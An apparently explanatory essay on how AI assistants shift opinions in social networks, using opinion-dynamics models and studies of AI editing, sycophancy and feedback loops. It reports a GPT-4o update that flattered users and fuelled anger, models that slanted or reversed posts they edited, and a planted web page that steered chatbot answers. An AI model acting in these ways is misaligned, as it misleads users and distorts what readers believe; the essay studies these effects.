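An assistant can influence people who never use it, because its users talk to other people. Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.4 and keeps 30 per cent of their weight on it. Half of the population gives another 10 per cent to an assistant whose opinion is 0.9, and everyone gives their remaining weight to the population's average opinion. Users settle at 0.493 and non-users at 0.45, so the non-users move more than half as far as the users.

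In a simulation, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) had two persuaders argue opposite sides to a network of AI agents. Direct contact with a persuader moved agents towards that persuader's position with all four language models tested. Arguments that reached agents through their peers generally had a smaller effect. This second-hand effect was statistically significant with all four models for one persuader but with only two for the other. Among people, *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) found that language from a team's AI assistant carried over into how members talked to one another.

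### When AI edits what people say

In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, the AI rewrites what people say to one another, and nobody asks it for its opinion. LinkedIn's post-improvement button did this kind of rewriting for more than two years before the company withdrew it. The model also covers an AI that explains other people's posts, like the Grok feature described earlier.

The update rule is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with one change, which is that people respond to the edited version of what others think:

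xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)[wᵢ₁y₁(t) + … + wᵢₙyₙ(t)]

Here yⱼ is person j's opinion as it appears after editing. In the simplest version, the AI keeps a share m of the original opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed value, ν:

y = mx + (1 − m)ν

The value ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it passes on unchanged. It need not be in the middle of the scale. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, the AI changes a post's opinion from 0.4 to 0.46.

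Putting the second formula into the first splits the update into three parts:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)m[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + (1 − λᵢ)(1 − m)ν

The last part is a constant weight multiplied by a constant opinion, which is what a fixed source at ν would contribute. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor" for this reason. If λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, each person's new opinion is 30 per cent their original opinion, 56 per cent other people's and 14 per cent the AI's, so the source weight β is 0.14.

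Unlike an assistant that people consult, the invisible neighbour influences those who read the posts it edits, not those who wrote them. A non-user therefore moves as far as a user if both start with the same opinion and read the same people. Its influence is also harder to ignore. Someone at 0.4 with a confidence range of 0.2 would disregard an assistant at 0.7, but would take into account a friend's post that had been edited from 0.4 to 0.46.

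### How a small slant grows

If everyone starts with an opinion of 0.4, the AI's first edits add 0.06 to what people appear to think. Readers absorb part of this and write their next posts from a slightly higher opinion, and the AI edits those too. The average opinion rises to 0.442 after one round, 0.466 after two and 0.490 after five, and settles at 0.495. The total shift of 0.095 is about 1.6 times the 0.06 added by the first edits.

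Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that this amplification factor is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

For λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the formula gives 0.7/0.44, or about 1.59. It holds only if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The second condition is met, for example, if the two people in each pair of friends give each other equal weight.

The factor depends heavily on stubbornness. With m still at 0.8, it is 3.2 for λ = 0.1 but only 0.83 for λ = 0.5, so a stubborn enough population shifts by less than the slant in a single edit. Lighter editing raises the factor but reduces the shift. With m = 0.95 and λ = 0.3, the first edits add only 0.015, and the network multiplies this by 2.1 to give 0.031. Heavy editing is amplified less because the average cannot pass ν.

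### How much slant editing adds

To measure the slant, Tsirtsis and colleagues had the nine models mentioned earlier edit human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics. Five text classifiers then scored each original and its edited version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The classifiers' combined results matched the human labels for about 87 per cent of the original posts and 90 per cent of the arguments.

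Edits by Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, shifted posts significantly on all six topics in the Twitter data. They moved posts against atheism and in favour of abortion, feminism, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Since the edits favoured both Clinton and Trump, some of the slant may come from a tendency to favour whatever a post is about rather than from a political leaning.

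The opinions a model expresses when asked don't reliably predict how it edits posts. The correlation between the two was only 0.41 across models and topics. On atheism, the models expressed positive opinions but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction.

These estimates exclude edits that reversed a post's position, because users would be unlikely to publish them. Such reversals were common. When Gemma edited posts against feminism, 61 per cent of the results were scored as supportive, compared with 19 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model turned a sarcastic post tagged as calling climate change a hoax into an earnest one tagged #ClimateAction. Some apparent reversals are probably classifier errors, but the main estimates still assume that users are fairly attentive.

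Real users may be less attentive than that. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23 per cent of these versions, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 per cent of cases. In a follow-up study, warnings about distortion did not reliably change either behaviour.

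The edited text also influences its readers. In another follow-up with 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs that most changed how the writer came across, and there was no difference for those that changed it little.

### The Twitter simulation

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations using a curve estimated from Gemma's edits for each topic, because real edits do not follow a straight line. Their main network, taken from Twitter, had 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. At the start of each run, they picked a random share of users whose posts the AI would always edit.

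In the main abortion example, 40 per cent of users started with opinions around 0.75 and the rest around 0.25, for an average of 0.45. Typical stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, the average stayed on the anti-abortion side, but it rose as AI edited the posts of a larger share of users. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

In a series of simulations of opinion on abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average slant of a single edit. Gemma edited the posts of 60 per cent of users in these simulations, while stubbornness and the initial balance of opinion varied. The figure is a ratio, so a slant of 0.02 would become a shift of about 0.18. In the straight-line model, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is stubbornness. This limit is 2.3 for a stubbornness of 0.3, and a factor of 8.9 would need a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The simulation's curves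 and network differ from the formula's assumptions, but 8.9 is still better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

The average opinion settled in all three networks. Some people kept changing their minds, unless stubbornness was high, in the Twitter and Google Plus networks, which have one-way links. Everyone's opinion settled in the Facebook network, where all links are mutual.

### Whether the result is polarisation

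These results concern the average opinion and don't show whether the gap between camps grows or shrinks. Published work on related models leaves that question largely open. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2025) calculates limits on how far outside sources can move opinions in a network, but leaves their effect on polarisation to future research. The straight-line model is simple enough to yield an answer, although the derivation below is an illustration, not a result from Tsirtsis and colleagues.

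A pattern of disagreement describes how far each person's opinion is above or below the average. When everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the opinions they hear, certain patterns keep their shape and change only in size. The number that multiplies such a pattern is called its eigenvalue, μ. If μ is 0.9, one round of listening, with no stubbornness, leaves 90 per cent of that disagreement.

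For two equal camps that each give a share s of their conversational weight to their own side, the eigenvalue μ is 2s − 1, so a μ of 0.9 means that each camp gives 95 per cent of its weight to its own side. The speed of agreement depends on this share rather than on how many friends people have. *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008) gives the example of someone with nine friends in their own group and one outside it. Doubling both numbers still leaves a tenth of the influence coming from outside, so agreement is no quicker.

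Suppose everyone is equally stubborn and weights are symmetrical, so that each person gives another the same weight they receive. Any disagreement can then be split into patterns of this kind, which develop independently. If a pattern starts with size d and settles at size D, then

D = λd + (1 − λ)mμD

The neutral point ν has dropped out because it adds the same amount to everyone. Solving for D gives

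D = d × λ / (1 − m(1 − λ)μ)

Without AI, m is 1. For λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.9, 0.81 of the original disagreement then remains. With AI editing at m = 0.8, only 0.60 remains. (Patterns with a negative eigenvalue, in which people mostly hear those who disagree with them, shrink slightly less with the AI than without it.)

Two camps at 0.2 and 0.6 settle at 0.238 and 0.562 without AI, and at 0.374 and 0.616 with an AI whose neutral point is 0.7. The AI's uniform bias therefore leaves both camps higher than they would have been without it, and also reduces their disagreement, since the gap between them is 0.242 instead of 0.324.

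This holds only if the bias is uniform. If the lower camp's editor had a neutral point of 0.1 and the upper camp's had one of 0.9, the gap would widen from 0.4 and settle at 0.445.

### If editing makes people sound more extreme

The derivation also assumes that m is below 1, meaning that editing draws opinions together, but the evidence for this is mixed. Röttger and colleagues had readers rate the paragraphs without knowing which ones an AI had written. The AI versions were more alike on 22 of 29 measures, such as how confident the writer seemed. But they also made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, in their political opinions.

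If an opinion 25 points from the middle appeared to be 29.5 points from it, m would be 1.18, with a neutral point of 0.5. This translation is rough, because a rating of how extreme someone sounds is not a position on the issue. With λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.9, the formula would then give a final disagreement 1.17 times the original. Camps that started at 0.25 and 0.75 would end 0.58 apart, compared with 0.41 without AI.

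The final gap is wider than the starting gap whenever m × μ exceeds 1, however stubborn people are. With m = 1.18, this happens if people do more than about 92 per cent of their listening within their own camp. In more mixed populations the gap still narrows, but by less than it would without the AI.

Developers could reduce this effect by generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, this cut the added extremity by 55 per cent, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version fell from 59 to 49 per cent. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help.

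### Uneven adoption

If AI users are spread evenly through the population, partial adoption only weakens the editing. If 60 per cent of people use an editor with m = 0.8, the effective m is 0.88, and the average rises from 0.4 to 0.466, compared with 0.495 with full adoption. The effect on the gap between camps is quite different if one camp uses the AI more than the other.

The table uses the same two camps, starting at 0.2 and 0.6, and the same AI, with m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7.

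| Who uses the AI | Lower camp | Upper camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.238 | 0.562 | 0.324 |
| Everyone | 0.374 | 0.616 | 0.242 |
| Only the upper camp | 0.244 | 0.602 | 0.358 |
| Only the lower camp | 0.371 | 0.583 | 0.212 |

Each camp hears mostly its own members, so the AI's editing mainly affects the camp that uses it. If only the camp nearer the AI's neutral point uses it, the gap between the camps ends up wider than with no AI. If only the more distant camp uses it, the gap ends up narrower than if everyone did.

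In the United States, Democrats and Republicans use chatbots at almost the same rate. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use is rising in every age group, but that adults under 50 are the most likely to use chatbots. This age difference could widen the gap between generations on questions where younger people already stand closer to the AI's neutral point, and narrow it on others. Pew Research Center also found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily and 13 per cent use them for news, so second-hand influence could reach many people who never ask a chatbot about current affairs.

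People's use of an AI may also change with their opinions. In one version of their simulation, Tsirtsis and colleagues had people use the AI less as their opinions became firmer. Surprisingly, the more readily people gave up the AI, the further the average opinion moved in its direction. This suggests that fewer edits don't always mean less influence.

### When AI changes who talks to whom

The calculations so far keep μ fixed, but AI help can also change whom people choose to talk to. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, put 711 Americans into small online groups to discuss divisive topics for four rounds. Participants could switch groups after each round. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that firmly supported the user's own view. In others, it suggested messages that also acknowledged the other members'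 views and looked for common ground.

With no AI, the groups' opinions gradually grew further apart. They did so almost three times as fast when the AI promoted each user's own view. However, a second measure of segregation, the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, did not differ significantly. AI suggestions that took others into account reduced that correlation by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 6.4 per cent of participants ever changed their stated opinion, so the changes came almost entirely from people moving between groups.

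This happened even though many people made little use of the AI. Between 18 and 26 per cent never sent a suggested message, and more than 70 per cent used suggestions for fewer than half of their messages. But the heaviest users also sent the most messages, so the AI's share of the conversation was larger than the number of heavy users would suggest. The same advice about finding common ground had no detectable effect on segregation when participants saw it but had to write their own messages.

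In the disagreement formula, mixing of this kind can reduce disagreement as much as editing does. If people did 85 per cent of their listening within their own camp instead of 95 per cent, μ would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. With λ = 0.3 and no editing, 0.59 of the original disagreement would remain instead of 0.81, about the same reduction as the AI editor produced.

### A network of people and AI participants

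In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) tested a network in which people and AI participants both pass on statements. The network was a five-by-five grid. Fourteen positions started with a statement that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, and the other eleven with a statement that it doesn't. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at every position read the statements there and at the neighbouring positions, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views.

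One network had only human participants, another had only copies of the model Grok 4 Fast, and a third had equal numbers of each. People did not know which statements came from an AI. The researchers coded each final statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarisation as the variance of these scores. The variance started at about 0.99 in every network.

| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Correlation between neighbours |
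|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| AI only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network ended with the least polarisation, but the human and mixed conditions ran only once each. The AI-only runs give an idea of how much results vary by chance. Their average has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.49, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3. If the other networks vary as much, a difference of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

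The score was low because statements denying the health risk disappeared from the mixed network, leaving mostly positive and neutral ones. A network with only those two kinds can't score above 0.25, even if they are evenly split. The group had moved towards one side of the question rather than simply meeting in the middle.

The instructions probably encouraged agreement as well, since participants had to represent the group's view rather than their own. When the researchers told participants in AI-only networks to give their own opinions, final polarisation averaged 0.57, compared with 0.36 under the original instructions. The AI participants also read their neighbours' statements before responding, so, unlike the invisible neighbour, they could be influenced by them.

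## Whether assistants really receive no influence from users

An assistant adjusts to the user within a conversation, but is otherwise very nearly a fixed source for any single user. It is less obviously fixed for users as a group, since companies train assistants on what people write and how they rate earlier answers.

Suppose a company adjusts its assistant towards the average opinion of a million users, and each new version moves 10 per cent of the way there. If one user's opinion moves from 0.4 to 0.9, this shifts the next version by 0.00000005. If all million users make the same move, the shift is 0.05. Users' influence on the assistant can therefore be far too weak for any one user to notice and still matter for the population.

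Even weak influence from users on an assistant can change what the theorems predict. Alvim and colleagues' guarantee of consensus requires that every person be able to influence every other, directly or through others, and an assistant that learns from all its users connects them in this way. In practice, the effect depends heavily on how long users' influence takes to reach the assistant, which ranges from a day to many months.

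### Web pages that assistants read

Many assistants search the web before they answer, so a new page can affect the answers other people get without any retraining. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. He recalls in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

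One person had changed the answer for everybody, but only on a question that hardly anyone else had written about. A journalist at Business Insider then published a rival page with herself as champion, but the AI still named Germain. He thinks this was because several other pages mentioned his claim by then, including a BBC article explaining that it was false. One more page would presumably make almost no difference on abortion or immigration, where an assistant can draw on a vast number of pages.

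Businesses use this route too. Germain mentions a study of requests for the best product of some kind. In about 44 per cent of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own page that ranked the company first.

This influence can disappear quickly. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that both Google and ChatGPT stopped naming Germain after the publicity. Google also tightened its policy, according to ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation*. In The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026), a Google spokesperson described the fight against manipulation as a continuing cat-and-mouse game.

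### Ratings from users

Late in training, a company has a model write many answers, scores them and adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. The score can include users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

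OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it beforehand had liked it, and OpenAI went with the users' judgement. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

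Users had helped to change an assistant for everyone, including people who had never rated an answer, but they had not pulled it towards their average opinion. People on both sides of a question may prefer answers that agree with them, and an assistant can please both sides only by telling them different things. Ratings therefore seem more likely to make an assistant sycophantic than to change its position. In the earlier formula for partial sycophancy, they would raise c, the share of the answer that reflects the user's view, and leave the fixed view a unchanged.

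This route takes weeks or months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks.

### Text written with AI help

Assistants also learn from public writing, some of which people wrote with an assistant's help. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, participants left about three quarters of the AI-written versions of their political paragraphs unchanged. If people publish such text and a later model learns from it, the earlier assistant's slant appears in the training data as human opinion. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this feedback loop in general terms and models its consequences.

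It is hard to tell whether the loop has already changed any assistant's position, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways at once. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a loop in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. They reasoned that if newer models learn from people whom earlier models influenced, this variety should start to fall faster when a new version takes over.

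On their main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three version changes in the data. The other results are less consistent. Over the whole period, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six tests pointed to less variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred.

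The study is weak evidence that users influence assistants in return, because one-way influence from a new version could narrow what people write about even if its developers had used no recent user data. The study does give an idea of how long any return influence would take. Judging by the dates in their names, the versions came out roughly three to eight months apart, and a change in public opinion must show up in the training data before it can affect a new version.

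### Changes to an assistant's instructions

Companies can also respond to users without retraining a model. Late on the Sunday night, two days after the release, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. It began restoring the old version only after that.

Instructions can change an assistant's position as well as its manner. For example, the guideline caused most of Grok's slant on posts about abortion. Tsirtsis and colleagues also added a range of political viewpoints to the instructions of models that edit posts. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the edits' slant in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

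The strength and direction of this return link vary, because a company chooses which complaints to act on, and those complaints may not come from typical users. Google tightened its policy after a journalist's experiment, and Brookings connected the changes in Grok to the shift in Washington politics. In a model, the assistant's position would stay constant for weeks or months and then jump.

### An assistant that averages its users

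At the opposite extreme from a fixed source is an assistant with no opinion except the average of its users' opinions. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulated 500 people who consult an "oracle" of this kind. In the version without any outside information, each person's update is

new opinion = β × oracle + (1 − β) × average of the people within range

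Starting opinions were random. Rodrigo tried confidence ranges from 0.02 to 0.16 and source weights from 0.01 to 0.32, with five runs for each combination.

If everyone always consulted the oracle, they reached consensus at every oracle weight β, even 0.01. Everyone hears the same number from the oracle, so it cancels out when we subtract one person's new opinion from another's. The result is 1 − β times the difference between two averages of people's opinions, and those averages cannot differ by more than the spread of the whole population. With β = 0.01, the spread therefore shrinks by at least 1 per cent every round.

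This argument holds wherever the oracle's number comes from. If nobody is stubborn and everyone always listens to the same source, feedback from users affects which opinion they agree on but not whether they agree.

But when people heeded the oracle only if it was within their confidence range, separate groups usually remained, much as they did without an oracle. For example, if two equal camps are at 0.3 and 0.7, the oracle is at 0.5, too far from either camp to influence people with a range of 0.16.

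Some of these runs still ended in consensus, mostly when ranges were wide and the oracle's weight was low. Rodrigo suggests that the oracle draws more people to its position when it moves them slowly, which resembles Hegselmann's finding that a weaker source can win more followers.

Groups can also merge when the camps are unequal in size. Suppose 80 per cent of people are at 0.3 and 20 per cent at 0.7, again with a range of 0.16. The oracle starts at the average, 0.38, so only the large camp hears it. As that camp moves up, it raises the average, and the oracle stays ahead of it. With β = 0.1, the large camp reaches 0.5 after about 35 rounds. The small camp then comes within range of the oracle, and everybody ends at about 0.54, far above the starting average. An assistant that reports the exact average of its users can thus move a majority most of the way towards a minority that at first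 ignores it.

Rodrigo also gave some people access to the true answer, set at 0.8, as in the earlier model of truth seekers. When everyone had access, they all reached 0.8, but a heavily weighted oracle could delay them. In that case, they first gathered around the oracle's value and then moved slowly towards the truth together.

The oracle helped when only some people had access to the truth. Without it, truth seekers who gave the truth a high weight moved too fast for the others to follow. If everyone always consulted the oracle and gave it enough weight, 5 per cent of people with access could bring the whole population to 0.8. Training the oracle only on the people with access made little difference to how close the population came to the truth.

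The "true" value can be false in this model too, so a small group with a firm false belief could have influence in the same way. People who never change their minds may therefore be able to steer an averaging assistant to their view, even though it has no fixed opinion itself.

Real training data do not count everyone equally either. Acemoglu and colleagues study a majority and a minority who talk mostly among themselves and also rely on an AI. The AI starts with no information of its own. In each round it moves towards a weighted average of people's beliefs, with more weight on those who supply more of its training data. Everyone ends up agreeing, and Acemoglu and colleagues ask how close the agreed estimate comes to the plain average of what people knew at the start.

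If the majority makes up 60 per cent of people and both groups rely equally on the AI, the formula gives a threshold of about 69 per cent of the training weight. When the majority's share is above this, the AI makes the final estimate less accurate, and the error grows as the groups become more segregated. If people rely little on the AI, giving the minority extra weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

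The speed at which the AI updates also matters. If it is too fast, practically no choice of training weights improves accuracy across the full range of segregation and AI use that the researchers consider. A fast AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced, whereas a slow one retains more of what people believed earlier.

### The three-person example with a source that moves

The earlier example had three people at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a confidence range of 0.25 and a fixed source at 0.9. With β = 0.6, the source pulled person 3 away from the other two. In a variant of this example, the source also moves. In each round, it adopts the average of its own opinion and the opinions of people within 0.25 of it.

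| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.780 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.791 | 0.791 |

The group still splits, because person 3 responds to the source's starting position and is 0.28 away from person 2 by the end of the first round. The source moves too late to prevent this, but because it moves, person 3 ends at 0.79 instead of 0.9, and the final gap is 0.34 instead of 0.45.

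At lower weights, the feedback makes more difference:

| Source weight | People's final opinions, fixed source | People's final opinions, moving source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.79 |

With β = 0.3, all three people still end up agreeing with the source, but the source has moved most of the way down towards them. With β = 0.1, the moving source has more influence than the fixed one. The fixed source loses its only listener after one round. The moving source follows person 3 downwards, stays within range and eventually comes within range of the others.

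The example greatly exaggerates the feedback, because person 3 alone makes up half of the source's new opinion in the first round. If the source instead moved 5 per cent of the way towards its listeners' average in each round, person 3 would end at 0.88 with β = 0.6, close to the result for a fixed source.

### Predictions that shape what they predict

An AI system can also learn each person's opinion separately and feed it back to that person. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, model a platform that repeats three steps:

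1. It shows people content that reflects its predictions of their opinions. Each person's starting opinion for the period is β times the prediction plus 1 − β times their original opinion.
2. People talk to one another under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with some stubbornness towards that starting opinion.
3. The platform observes the resulting opinions and retrains its model to predict them.

In the simplest case the predictions are perfect, so the platform gives each person back the opinion they last expressed, without adding any slant. Wu and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same number of contacts, the same stubbornness and the same β, the variance of opinions still falls as β rises, while the average stays the same. As β approaches 1, people approach consensus, even though their stubbornness would keep them apart without the platform.

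The method of splitting disagreement into patterns, used earlier for AI editing, shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that without the platform a share ψ of a disagreement survives each period of conversation. With the platform, the share that remains in the long run is

ψ(1 − β) / (1 − βψ)

When stubbornness is 0.3 and each camp does 95 per cent of its listening within its own side, ψ is 0.81. The platform reduces the surviving disagreement to 77 per cent of the original at β = 0.2, 68 per cent at β = 0.5 and 30 per cent at β = 0.9.

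This seems to contradict the earlier result that an assistant that echoes its users slows agreement. In the earlier formula, the echo took weight away from other people's opinions, whereas here it takes weight away from the person's original opinion and gives it to one that conversation has already softened. Whether a real assistant that remembers its users slows or speeds agreement may depend on which of these opinions loses weight.

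Wu and colleagues also ran simulations on a network of 2,163 people from the social networking site Pokec, using the attitudes to smoking in their profiles. After 30 rounds of retraining, the variance in opinions was close to zero. The same happened when the predictions came from imperfect statistical models. But the simulated people took about 90 per cent of their starting opinions from the predictions on average, far more than the persuasion experiments suggest for chatbots.

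The platform can also connect people who never talk to each other. If it lacks data on someone and predicts that they hold the average opinion of the people it does observe, a change in those people's views reaches that person through the prediction, even if they ignore everyone they know. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) gives the example of someone who looks at five products and buys a laptop. A stranger who looks at the same five the next day gets a recommendation for that laptop.

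Feedback also strengthens deliberate steering. In another simulation, the platform kept pushing 10 per cent of people towards 1 and predicted everyone else as usual. A person who ignored the platform completely still moved further from their original opinion with each retraining, because the people around them kept moving. A model with a static platform would not have shown most of this gradual effect. These results apply most directly to personalised feeds, since a general assistant does not usually try to predict each user's opinion.

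### How feedback can lock in a mistake

Qiu and colleagues study certainty as well as agreement. In their model, many people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity with some random error. An AI combines their beliefs and reports the result, and each person then combines the report with their own measurements. People treat the report as independent evidence although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs, and the double counting repeats.

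The outcome depends on the product of the number of people, how much the AI trusts each of them, and how much each of them trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means taking a reported belief at face value. The group eventually finds the true value if the product is at most 1, but becomes certain of a wrong one if it is above 1. With 100 people, the threshold is a trust of 0.1 in each direction, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

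A piece of evidence loses or gains weight each time it goes round the loop. With a product of 0.9, the repeats add up to a limited total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). Old evidence then counts for too much, but new measurements eventually outweigh it. With a product of 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the errors in the first few measurements gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them. In all 15 simulations with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value.

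Passing the threshold depends on the AI's total trust in its users. Having millions of users does not by itself make this easy, because an AI that learns from more people gives each of them less weight. The model also leaves out fact-checking and information the AI gets from elsewhere, both of which work against lock-in.

To study opinions expressed in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with different views on a topic from an internet debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority, which read all their statements and sent back a summary. On each of four topics, opinions converged on a position near 0.1 or 0.9. In one case, the opinions started in two camps with an average close to 0.5 and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

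An oracle that averaged opinions would have left that group near the middle, so the language model must have added a bias of its own, such as a preference for the more popular view or a slant on the topic. Because the same model played both the authority and the people, the simulation cannot show which role introduced the bias. But it suggests that an assistant can learn everything it reports from its users and still move them in a direction that could not be predicted from their average opinion.

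### When a fixed source is a fair approximation

Much depends on whether the assistant changes more slowly than its users. Suppose the users all start with the same opinion and cover a share β of the distance to the assistant in every round, while the assistant covers a share κ of the distance to them. They eventually meet at

(κ × users' starting opinion + β × assistant's starting opinion) / (κ + β)

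For users at 0.4, an assistant at 0.9 and rounds of one month, the final opinions are as follows.

| Users' monthly movement (β) | Assistant's monthly movement (κ) | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.45 |

In the second row, the users reach 0.742 after a year, compared with 0.759 if the assistant never moves, so treating the assistant as fixed causes an error of less than 0.02. In the last row, the assistant does almost all of the moving, and the fixed-source model would wrongly predict that the users end up at 0.9.

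Persuasion experiments are close to the first row. The conversation lasts minutes, the model stays the same, and no participant can affect what the next one hears. An assistant can also reasonably be treated as a fixed source during an election campaign of a few weeks, provided the company does not change the model or its instructions and many web pages cover the question.

The approximation is least reliable for the long-run effects of everyday use. β seems to be very small in that setting, so even slow feedback from users can determine where opinions meet. Users' attitudes hardly moved in the eight-week experiment, and a company could easily release a new version of its assistant in that time.

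Some feedback makes less difference than the formula suggests. If the assistant also has a permanent pull towards one view, for example from a written policy or a large stock of older text, everyone still ends up at that view as long as nobody else is stubborn, as in the earlier example with Cleo. The feedback only delays the result that a fixed source would produce.

Assuming that the assistant's position is constant requires more caution in bounded confidence models, because a small movement by the source can bring someone into range or leave them outside it. Researchers who follow users for more than a few weeks could test the assumption by asking the assistant the same questions throughout the study, from an account with no history. If its answers drift or jump, they can use the recorded positions in the opinion model instead of a constant.
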